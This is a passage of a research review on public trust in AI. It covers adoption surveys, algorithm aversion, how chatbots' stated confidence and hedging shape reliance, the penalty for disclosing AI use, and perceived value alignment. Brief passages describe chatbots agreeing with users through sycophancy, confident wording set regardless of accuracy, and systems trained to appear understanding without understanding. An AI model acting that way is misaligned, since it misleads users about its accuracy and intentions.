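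A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could better show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. If trust leads to use, then among people who use AI equally often in January, those who trust it more should be using it more by June. If use leads to trust, people who start using AI in January for reasons unrelated to trust should trust it more by June. An experiment would be more convincing. An employer could test whether use leads to trust by giving AI tools to a randomly chosen half of its staff and measuring everyone's trust a few months later. It could test whether trust leads to use by explaining the tools' safeguards to a random half and counting who then uses them. This second test would work only if the explanation changed how much people trusted the tools.

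### Use has grown without trust

Comparing surveys from different years can't replace a panel study, but it does provide some evidence against simple theories of how adoption depends on trust. Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in their study in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the share of employees in those countries who used AI at work at all had risen from 54% to 67%, and the share who said their organisation used it had risen from 34% to 71%. Over the same period, average trust in AI at work fell from 4.5 to 4.3 on the survey's scale, with meaningful declines in ten countries. The share of employees who trusted it fell from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan.

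Trust fell during two years of rapid adoption. It should have risen before or along with use if a lack of trust had been the main thing holding people back, and it should also have risen if using AI simply made people trust it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more realistic after meeting "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make up, which would mean that their trust became better calibrated. This is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require comparing people's trust with the accuracy of the tools they used. The meaning of the question had also changed. In 2022 "AI" might have brought to mind a spam filter or a robot, whereas by 2024 most people would have thought of ChatGPT.

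More recent surveys agree that use has kept growing, but they say less about trust:

- In NORC's surveys, the share of Americans who never used AI in their private lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. NORC measured trust only in November, when 5% had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some.
- Google found that chatbot use in the US rose from 29% to 40% in a year, while only 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks.
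- The polling company Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, almost as many people were nervous about AI as excited, and often the same people were both. Attitudes had moved little since 2023.
- The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* recorded a near doubling of weekly use of generative AI in a year, from 18% to 34%.

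Excitement and nervousness differ from trust, because a person may be nervous about AI taking jobs and still trust its advice on tax. The best evidence that trust has fallen as use has risen is therefore still the Melbourne comparison, which ends in early 2025. However, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern, even though trust and adoption varied widely and Western countries were very worried.

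### Usefulness without trust

NORC's figures imply that about 85% of Americans who trust information from AI use it in their private lives, compared with about 40% of those who have little or no trust in it. But they also imply that roughly a fifth of American adults, or nearly a third of all users, use AI for personal purposes despite having little or no trust in the information it gives.

Use doesn't closely follow trust across age groups either. Adults between 30 and 44 were the least trusting, with 42% having some or a lot of trust, yet 65% of them used AI in their private lives. Among people over 60, half trusted it and half used it. Older Americans evidently have reasons other than distrust for not using AI. The 30–44 group also gives some support to the view that adoption depends on trust. It was the only group whose personal use fell between August and November 2025, from 70% to 65%,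 as its opinion of AI's effect on society worsened, though a five-point fall in a small subsample could easily be chance.

Older research on technology would have predicted much of this. In the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989, people adopt a technology if they think it will be useful and easy to use, and trust is not a factor. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues extended the approach to include the influence of other people and practical support, such as access and help. Other researchers have added trust, notably for online shopping, where customers have to pay a seller they can't see.

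The reasons people give for avoiding AI at work fit this family of models well. Gillespie and colleagues asked the 27% of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't, and let them give more than one reason. Of these employees, 58% said AI tools were not helpful or necessary for their work, and 19% preferred to work without them. Fewer said they didn't know how to use AI tools (14%) or weren't allowed to (14%). Only 12% mentioned distrust, the same share that mentioned cost or lack of access. Distrust was among the top three reasons in several rich countries, including the US and Australia, but even there no more than 20% chose it.

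Social pressure, by contrast, can lead people to use AI without trusting it. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it at work. The benefits are also easy to notice. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. A user can see that an email took two minutes instead of ten without having a view on whose interests the assistant serves.

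Outside work, distrust may be more of a barrier. The University of South Carolina found in an American survey that lack of trust was the top reason people avoided ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, since the workplace finding covers employees and AI tools of any kind, while this one covers the general public and only ChatGPT. Still, it is risky to conclude from workplace surveys alone that distrust stops very few people from using AI.

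### Trust and what people hand over

The evidence could mean that trust matters little for use, which depends instead on usefulness and access. It could instead mean that trust has only a modest effect on whether people use AI but a large effect on what they let it do. Someone with no trust in a chatbot might still ask it for film recommendations, because a bad film only wastes an evening. Letting it move savings between accounts would take more trust. A count of AI users would not capture this difference, because it would include people who do either.

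The trust people report in AI varies with the stakes. The Economics Observatory cites a YouGov poll of December 2025 in which 15% of Americans trusted AI in financial services, while 48% trusted it not much or not at all. Leisure and entertainment was the only sector in which trust was as common as distrust. But the poll measured only opinions, and showing that trust governs delegation would require comparing those opinions with what people actually hand over to AI.

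Behaviour at work fits the second reading less well. Among employees who used AI, 66% told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 42% did so at least sometimes. About half had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to public AI tools. The survey had used relying on output and sharing information as examples of trust. Unless nearly all of the carelessness came from people who trusted AI, people who had doubts about it did these things too. The risk of the uploads fell largely on the employer, so the employee may have felt little need for trust.

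Similarly, most people who get news from chatbots don't say they trust AI-generated news, but hardly any make a habit of checking it. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an account of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 44% of these users trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

The gap between use and trust may be smaller than it looks. On Nguyen's account, someone who accepts a chatbot's summary without questioning it already trusts it, even if they say otherwise in a survey. Answering a survey makes people reflect, and many then remember that AI makes mistakes. Their doubt is sincere, but it doesn't come to mind when they are working to a deadline. Surveys would then underestimate how much people trust AI when they use it.

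The evidence supports the first reading for trying AI and for everyday, low-stakes use. The second is plausible for slow decisions that people make with their own money, but the surveys contain little direct evidence of it. Routine work seems to fall in between, because when checking takes effort and someone else bears part of the consequences, people hand over more to AI than they say they would.

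### Systems people cannot avoid

Trust is most clearly connected with acceptance, which matters most for systems that individuals can't refuse. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports a 2025 survey that asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six good outcomes with AI. The most common answer was none of them, given by 35% of people on average. Another 25% were confident of only one or two, and 22% of five or six.

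People were more confident that AI would make services efficient than that it would make them fair. On average, 43% were confident that AI would tailor services better to individual needs and 42% that it would cut costs. Only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment, 34% expected openness about how the government used AI, and 32% thought it would protect their personal information. The Melbourne respondents similarly distinguished between what AI can do and what it might do to people. Confidence in a chatbot's ability may be enough for someone to use it, but a person whose disability payment depends on a computer has more reason to care about what it might do to them.

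Opinion is divided on the use of AI in welfare. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. Many people have probably never come across such a system, or don't know that they have. The 2025 survey's questions were about what governments could do in future, and up to a quarter of the answers were also neutral or "don't know".

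Enthusiasm for AI in private life doesn't automatically carry over to government use. In the Melbourne study, Gillespie and colleagues single out Norway and Latvia as advanced economies with comparatively high adoption, trust and acceptance of AI. But in the OECD survey, both are among the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in government use of it. The surveys' wording explains some of this difference. In the Melbourne study, at least 65% of Norwegians had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, whereas the OECD counted people as confident only if they chose a number above the midpoint of its scale.

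The OECD also found that people who trusted public institutions tended to be more optimistic about government AI, but that countries with high trust in institutions were not necessarily more optimistic than others. Comparing national averages can therefore miss the link between trust and optimism among individuals.

Claimants who distrust a welfare algorithm can't avoid it, but enough of them can make it politically difficult to keep. An earlier OECD review of 200 government uses of AI identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of them. Private companies can also meet resistance when they need public consent. The Economics Observatory notes that US senators, including Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, have pushed for a moratorium on building AI data centres, even though by one estimate more than half of US adults use AI. Not all of this opposition comes from distrust,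 since voters can trust a chatbot and still oppose the data centre that runs it because of the electricity it needs. Millions of people use AI every day, but they and their representatives still don't accept everything that companies and governments want to do with it.

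## Accuracy, errors and admissions of doubt

In surveys, people credit AI with more ability than goodwill. Ability is harder to judge than it looks. Answers are usually right or wrong, whereas a system's aims are hidden, but people mostly ask an AI system questions because they don't know the answers, so they can't check what it tells them. They rely instead on cues such as a confident tone, a long explanation or one memorable mistake. These cues lead them to abandon systems that do better than they would and to believe answers that are quite likely to be wrong.

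Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them computer scientists. The strongest predictors of trust were how expert and how ethically risky ChatGPT seemed to the students. They trusted it most for coding and summarising, where users can check the output by running the code or rereading the original text, and least for entertainment and producing citations. Of all the tasks, trust in its citations was most strongly linked to overall trust, though ChatGPT was already well known for inventing references.

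Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign of automation bias, or uncritical deference to a machine. It may also be that the question about references simply picks out the most trusting students, since a student who trusts ChatGPT even with references probably trusts it with everything. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others (3.1 against 3.4 on a five-point scale).

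### Leaving the better forecaster

The best-known research on distrust of good systems predates chatbots and concerns statistical forecasts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and used data such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well past applicants had done. They chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another group made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

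The model predicted the students' results much better than people did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, compared with 0.16 for human forecasts. But watching the model made people less likely to choose it, because they saw it make mistakes. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.5 among those who had watched it. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors, which were larger than the model's.

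Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although human errors on this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. The result also held when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human, but this group was still among the least likely to choose the model.

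Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in this research who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. The results therefore show something narrower than a general dislike of algorithms, though later papers often cite them as proof of one. Logg and colleagues' own experiments found a preference for algorithms. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. The researchers told some that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged those guesses.

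Logg and colleagues measured how much weight people gave the advice by dividing how far each person moved their guess by the distance between the first guess and the advice. Ignoring the advice scores 0% and adopting it completely scores 100%. The average was 45% for advice from the algorithm and 30% for advice from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 183 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 174 if the advice came from the algorithm, but only to 177 if it came from people.

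The preference also appeared in forecasts of hit songs and romantic attraction. It weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible. People are often willing to take an algorithm's advice at first, but they lose faith in it faster than in a person after seeing it fail. The task matters too. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a review that pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for a decision tailored to them. If either condition was not met, they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation on average. Patients may therefore want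 a doctor to look at a mole even when a computer would be more accurate, because they think their own circumstances matter.

Both conditions concern how an AI system seems to users, so a company could reduce aversion without improving its product. For example, an assistant that stores a user's name and past complaints may seem more personal without giving better advice.

Experts can also trust AI too much. In research published in *PNAS Nexus* and reported by PsyPost, experts reviewing grading decisions were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they believed it came from AI rather than a colleague. Many people say that human oversight would make them more willing to trust AI, but an overseer who defers to AI provides little of the protection they have in mind.

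### Long answers and misplaced confidence

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can read off the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. This probability, the model's internal confidence, is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Users don't normally see it, and the fluent explanation they do see may read equally well whether the probability was high or low.

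*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the accuracy of a model's answers. The 301 American participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the models were right only about half the time, and participants generally thought the models were more accurate than that.

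Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' ratings were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but not measurably better at judging whether it was. On the same test with pairs of answers, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference small enough to be chance.

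The experiment also varied how confident the models sounded by instructing them to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", which strongly affected participants. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it generated the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer can use the same kind of instruction to make doubtful answers sound certain, so stated confidence is a trust cue that developers can set almost independently of accuracy.

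Expressions of doubt can also carry information. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because they knew too little about the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Recognizing a doubtful answer therefore helps people only if they know a better one or where to find it.

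### What "I'm not sure" costs

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The rate was 96% after "I am certain it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's", 68% after the plain "I would answer it's", and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase, so only the large differences mean much.

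Admitting doubt can reduce people's trust in a system even when it helps them. In September 2023, 404 American crowdworkers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with the help of an AI search tool that was wrong on four. For one group, half of the tool's answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the tool 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people whose tool never hedged. They were also less willing to depend on it (2.9 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale), but they answered more questions correctly (73% versus 64%). Impersonal wording such as "It's unclear, but" had weaker effects and did not reduce people's willingness to depend on the tool.

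Almost anything that made people ignore the tool would have improved their accuracy, because it was wrong half the time and its hedges fell at random. People without any AI did about as well as the group that saw first-person hedges, at 74%. Hedging barely changed how trustworthy people thought the tool was, with ratings of about 3.9 in both groups, but it made them want to use the tool less. A few participants suspected that the hedges were there to avoid liability or to make the tool seem thoughtful.

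Milder doubt may not put people off. In an experiment with 156 people who played the word-guessing game Codenames with a language model's help, medium uncertainty produced more trust and better play than either high or low uncertainty, regardless of how accurate the model was. If that result holds more widely, a modest tone could become a way to engineer trust. In a more encouraging experiment on chatbot answers with citations, expressions of uncertainty made people check the sources more, and they then adopted fewer of the answers whose sources didn't match.

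Expressions of doubt are honest only if they depend on the quality of the answer. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents a system that retrieves a text and then answers from it. The system calculates how close the question, the text and the answer are in meaning, and words its reply accordingly. On a set of 90 pairs of questions and texts, it helped to identify uncertain answers and less often agreed with users too readily. But an answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken source would still get a high score, because the system measures closeness in meaning rather than truth.

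### Equal accuracy, different confidence

A chatbot's stated confidence can affect people's trust and the quality of their decisions differently. Suppose two medical chatbots, Bold and Careful, give identical answers to the same 100 questions, and 70 of the answers are right. Bold begins every answer with "I'm sure it's". Careful begins 60 answers that way, and 54 of those are right. It begins the other 40 with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 16 of those are right.

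Suppose also that people rely on these phrases as often as they did in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 88% of the time for the first and 4% for the second. When they don't rely on the chatbot, they look elsewhere and get the right answer 75% of the time.

| Out of 100 questions | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users rely on | 88.0 | 54.4 |
| Wrong decisions from relying on the chatbot | 26.4 | 6.2 |
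| Wrong decisions after looking elsewhere | 3.0 | 11.4 |
| All wrong decisions | 29.4 | 17.6 |

Bold earns far more trust but also leads to two-thirds more wrong decisions. A company that judged its chatbot by how often users followed its advice would choose Bold, and so would a researcher who measured trustworthiness that way.

The whole difference in results comes from the 40 doubtful answers, which are right 40% of the time, so Careful is better only if users can get more than 40% of those questions right by looking elsewhere. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had nowhere else to look, and better wording didn't improve their decisions.

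The hedges also have to be on the answers more likely to be wrong. If Careful hedged 40 answers at random, it would lose the same amount of trust, but its users would still make about 28 wrong decisions, hardly fewer than Bold's.

### Admitting the use of AI

People are also trusted less when they disclose that they use AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop.

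Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves. This gives honest people some protection, but only if concealment is likely to fail. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, for example, hiding the use of AI preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half.

In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, openness should count as evidence of integrity. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann try to explain why disclosing AI use reduces trust instead. They argue that disclosure first makes a person's way of working seem abnormal, which leads others to doubt the person's commitment and authenticity. An experiment with imagined scenarios supported this sequence.

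Their preliminary written interviews are weaker evidence. They asked 130 people about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, then asked further questions of the 76 who had concerns. In one question, they defined a kind of legitimacy partly as being "seen as common practice" and asked how the manager might have violated it. Respondents replied that using ChatGPT for hiring wasn't common practice, but the wording of the question had suggested that answer.

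If the penalty arises because using AI seems abnormal, it should shrink as AI becomes an ordinary part of work. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, it is unclear whether this will happen. In the 13 experiments, trust also fell among people who often used AI, which is one reason for doubt. However, someone who uses AI every day can still expect a professor, rather than AI, to read their essay.

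The form of a disclosure may matter as well. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, studied how the level of detail about AI use in news writing affects readers. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option of opening a fuller one. The paper concludes that there is a trade-off between readers' desire for transparency and their trust in news made with AI, so giving readers the information they ask for may make them trust the article less. Not every disclosure created this conflict.

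### After a mistake

A developer can sometimes fix a fault overnight, but users who saw the fault may not come back. Researchers call attempts to win them back "trust repair". A good record is not always enough, since participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues abandoned a model they had just watched outperform them. That model was consistently better than the participants, though, so the study didn't test how people respond to a model that visibly improves after a failure. Seeing errors doesn't always drive people away, either. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer an expert system's advice on logic problems after seeing it make mistakes.

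People seem more willing to use an algorithm if they expect it to improve. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports five studies in which 1,167 participants could take an algorithm's advice on financial or health tasks, with money depending on their choices. They used an algorithm more if it had a "learning" label, which signalled that its predictions would become more precise over time. Once accuracy passed a certain threshold, use of the labelled algorithm also grew faster than use of an unlabelled one. People were therefore responding partly to real performance, but the label also had its own effect, and a company could put the same label on a system that never improves.

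Giving users some control can also help, although the evidence is less consistent. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024) partly confirmed earlier findings that people are less averse to an algorithm when they have some control over its output, but it also encountered problems of reproducibility. Letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model reduced aversion, while letting them change its inputs did not. Control over both the process and the outcome worked no better than control over one of them. Most lay users probably can't tell which training algorithm is best, so the choice may make them more comfortable without making the system more accurate.

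None of these experiments tested an apology. In principle, an apology for a wrong answer addresses the wrong problem, because it expresses goodwill when the user has reason to doubt the system's ability. An explanation is more useful if it tells users which kinds of question to check. But if long explanations can raise confidence in wrong answers, a long explanation of an error might also restore unjustified confidence in the system.

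Users can sometimes check an AI's accuracy for themselves. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed Ishaan, a postgraduate who had come to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that some didn't exist. Another student, Tom, checked its answers, found them "accurate or close enough", and came to trust it more, though still not for important tasks.

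## Shared opinions, values and goodwill

A capable AI system can still fail the people it advises, because much of its advice depends on what matters most to someone as well as on what is true. In the same way, a skilled architect who cares about beauty may draw faultless plans for a house that is far too expensive for a client who cares about cost. Users can't inspect a system's priorities, so they look for signs that it shares their opinions and values. Those signs raise trust, but they are a poor guide to whether the system will serve their interests.

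### Why shared values produce trust

Most people can't judge for themselves whether a pesticide is safe, so they have to decide whether to trust the companies and regulators who say it is. In the 1990s the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich proposed that people decide by considering whether those in charge share their values. Their theory, which Michael Siegrist helped develop and test, is called salient value similarity. "Salient" means that only values that seem important in the situation count. A parent may trust a regulator who puts children's health first, without knowing or caring what the regulator thinks about religion.

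For *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (2000), Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values lead to trust in the people responsible for a technology, and this trust makes its benefits seem larger and its risks smaller. The model fitted the students' answers very well, but as in the Melbourne survey, the researchers assumed the direction of cause and effect.

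Looking for shared values is sensible because past experience is little help in situations nobody has faced before, as *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) points out. A client who values beauty and knows that the architect does too can predict decisions about staircases and windows that the two have never discussed.

Some shared values may increase trust more than others. In *Are we on the same page?*, a Dutch study of energy institutions, people trusted an institution more, and saw its values as closer to their own, when they and the institution both cared strongly about nature. Shared indifference to nature seems to build less trust, even though the person and the institution are just as similar.

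### From regulators to AI agents

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) tested the idea on AI agents. The 89 participants first filled in a questionnaire used to rank ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by their importance to each person. Five agents then advised each participant on how to rescue a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, but each added advice that expressed a different pair of values. One agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the next promoted the third and fourth, and so on.

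Participants who thought an agent's values were similar to their own also tended to trust it (rank correlation 0.46) and to see it as benevolent (0.47). When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. One of them said the agent thought the same way, "so I think he'd back me in my decisions".

But the experiment didn't work as planned, because participants rated the agent with their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the agent with their top two. That left the researchers with only a correlation, which could arise if people who liked an agent simply rated it highly on everything. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that values such as universalism, which were important to many participants in general, seemed irrelevant to a hostage rescue, while security seemed relevant. That is what a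 theory about *salient* values would predict. Some participants also seem to have read unintended values into the advice. A developer who builds an assistant around a user's real priorities therefore can't be sure that the user will recognise them.

Even a real match of values may not lead to trust. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated a person and a robot on a mission with varying levels of danger. When their values differed, trust stayed high when the danger was low and fell when the danger was high. But trust was also generally very low when both were extremely averse to risk. At low levels of danger, bold choices tended to bring better results in the short term, so the robot seemed too cautious even to a cautious partner.

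### Chatbots that take the user's side

A larger experiment provides better evidence that agreement itself raises trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK spend three to five minutes discussing one of five controversial questions with GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The questions concerned quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, higher taxes for the rich, animal research, and limits on free speech to prevent hate speech. Hidden instructions gave the model a side to argue and either an extrovert or an introvert personality, both chosen at random. Participants reported their own opinions and personality beforehand and rated the chatbot on five-point scales afterwards. Statements such as "The chatbot is reliable" measured trust.

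Participants trusted the model more if it agreed with them. The table shows how much each rating changed for every point that a participant's own opinion moved towards being in favour, on a scale from −2 to 2. (The paper's text presents these figures as correlations, but they match the slopes in its regression tables.)

| Rating of the chatbot | When it argued in favour | When it argued against |
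|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.29 | −0.24 |
| Competence | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +0.27 | −0.25 |
| Satisfaction | +0.22 | −0.14 |

According to these figures, someone strongly in favour would rate their trust in a model that agreed with them at about 3.9 out of 5, and in one that disagreed at about 2.9. Participants also rated models that agreed with them as warmer.

Matching the chatbot's personality to the user's did not increase trust. The standardised effect on trust was 0.218 for matching opinions and −0.069 for matching personalities. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extrovert model about equally, but introverts trusted the introvert model less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a chatbot as reserved as they were.

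The model's side was chosen at random, so liking the chatbot can't explain the agreement, though it might have in the hostage study. But the effect is modest, as the participant's opinion and the model's side together explained about 5% of the variation in trust. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over months of use.

The result for competence is the most troubling, because the same model, with the same knowledge, argued both sides, yet people thought it more capable when it argued theirs. Mayer and colleagues treat ability and benevolence as separate grounds for trust, but here a sign of shared outlook also affected judgements of ability. People may also infer good values from ability. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, question the unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI system will be a more moral one.

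Participants placed more trust in models that agreed with them and thought them more persuasive, but models that disagreed changed their opinions more. Part of this change may be a statistical effect, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, which in this experiment looks like movement towards the disagreeing model's view. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) found that an AI with dissimilar values had more effect on people's ethical decisions overall, but that when person and AI disagreed, people were more likely to give way to an AI with similar values. Both of that paper's findings could be true if a dissimilar AI disagrees more often and so has more chances to change someone's mind.

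Memory of past conversations or training that rewards sycophancy can make a chatbot take its user's side, even if nobody has written hidden instructions telling it to.

### Moral reasoning and tone

People judge an adviser's moral reasoning as well as its conclusions. Utilitarians believe the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone, which can mean harming one person to save several. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) compared trust in advisers who reasoned this way with trust in advisers who did not, in four studies with 2,604 people in the UK.

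In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find and kill everyone. Participants first gave their own view and then read advice from either a human or an AI. The utilitarian advisers appealed to the greater good, while the others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences.

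Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. They also placed much more trust in advisers they agreed with, with standardised coefficients between 0.48 and 0.63 in the first two studies. In dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less, even after controlling for agreement with the advice. This difference disappeared in dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether a parent should donate to a malaria charity abroad or towards a guide dog for a child at their son's school. People evidently objected more to a willingness to do harm than to utilitarian reasoning itself.

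In the second study, the penalty for recommending a sacrifice was smaller for AI advisers than for human ones. This may be because people expect AI to be utilitarian, and participants were more surprised when it was not. After agreeing with an AI once, they were also less inclined to expect further agreement than after agreeing with a human. If shared values earn trust because they help people predict future choices, a single shared answer should earn an AI less trust than it earns a person.

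Good moral advice has to change with the circumstances, but the last study suggests that users may mistake this for a lack of principle. Its 377 participants compared four advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing five others. In one variant the killer was a woman, and in another the bomb threatened about 1,000 people. Participants most trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing, and least trusted the one who changed sides only because the killer was a woman. An adviser who supported the killing only when it would save about 1,000 people did not earn reliably more trust than one who always supported it.

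Tone can also suggest goodwill. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people generally found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake, taking its warmth as a sign of good intentions. In serious cases, they attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent, especially when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off.

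### A scale for perceived alignment

Researchers have mostly written their own questions about whether users feel that an AI system shares their values, which makes their results hard to compare. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. The researchers gathered 1,429 statements from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts. Then 607 users rated the statements after each seeing one of six AI systems at work, such as a self-driving car or a travel chatbot. The researchers discarded careless responses and analysed the remaining 518.

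The answers formed two groups, or factors:

- **Value understanding** is the impression that a system grasps what matters to the user and why. One of its eight statements is that the system "can put itself in my shoes".
- **Value manifestation** is the impression that a system's actions and results reflect what the user wants. Its five statements are all negative, such as that the system "led me away from what I wanted", so people raise the score by disagreeing.

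An independent sample of 259 people confirmed this structure. Among the 225 whose answers were usable on every questionnaire, total trust correlated at 0.60 with value understanding and 0.64 with value manifestation. Perceived alignment and trust therefore share 35% to 41% of their variation. The link is strong, but some people must still have felt that a system suited their values without trusting it much, or the reverse.

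The scale also seems to measure competence. Value manifestation had its strongest correlation, 0.67, with the part of the trust questionnaire that covers reliability and competence. To test whether the scale could detect misalignment, Hegemann and colleagues compared a chatbot that planned a budget trip to London, England, with one that planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. Value manifestation scores were almost one standard deviation lower for the second chatbot. Ignoring the budget might reflect different priorities, but planning a trip to the wrong city is a failure of competence.

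Like any measure of perceived alignment, the scale can't show a system's actual aims, because users judge only from the behaviour they observe. The travel assistant that favours paying hotels could therefore score as well as an honest one. Two assistants with identical aims could get different scores if one gave better explanations. Hegemann and colleagues note that explanations might make users feel better understood without improving what the system does.

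They also suggest that developers could use the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained this way "may learn to appear understanding rather than to understand". They therefore recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

### Opinions, interests and a divided public

Serving people's interests sometimes requires disagreeing with them, or even departing from their own rules. Hegemann and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers a lecturer's email and refuses a student a thesis extension after a family emergency, because the lecturer has always refused such requests. The lecturer would have made an exception this time, but the assistant had only the lecturer's past decisions to go on, not the values behind them.

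The difficulty grows when a system serves a whole population. In Myers and Everett's first study, participants considered dilemmas about killing one person as a means of saving others. They favoured the killing in 42% of answers, opposed it in 46%, and were undecided in the rest. Any adviser that gives everyone the same definite answer will disagree with at least two-fifths of those people.

### Should the rich pay more tax?

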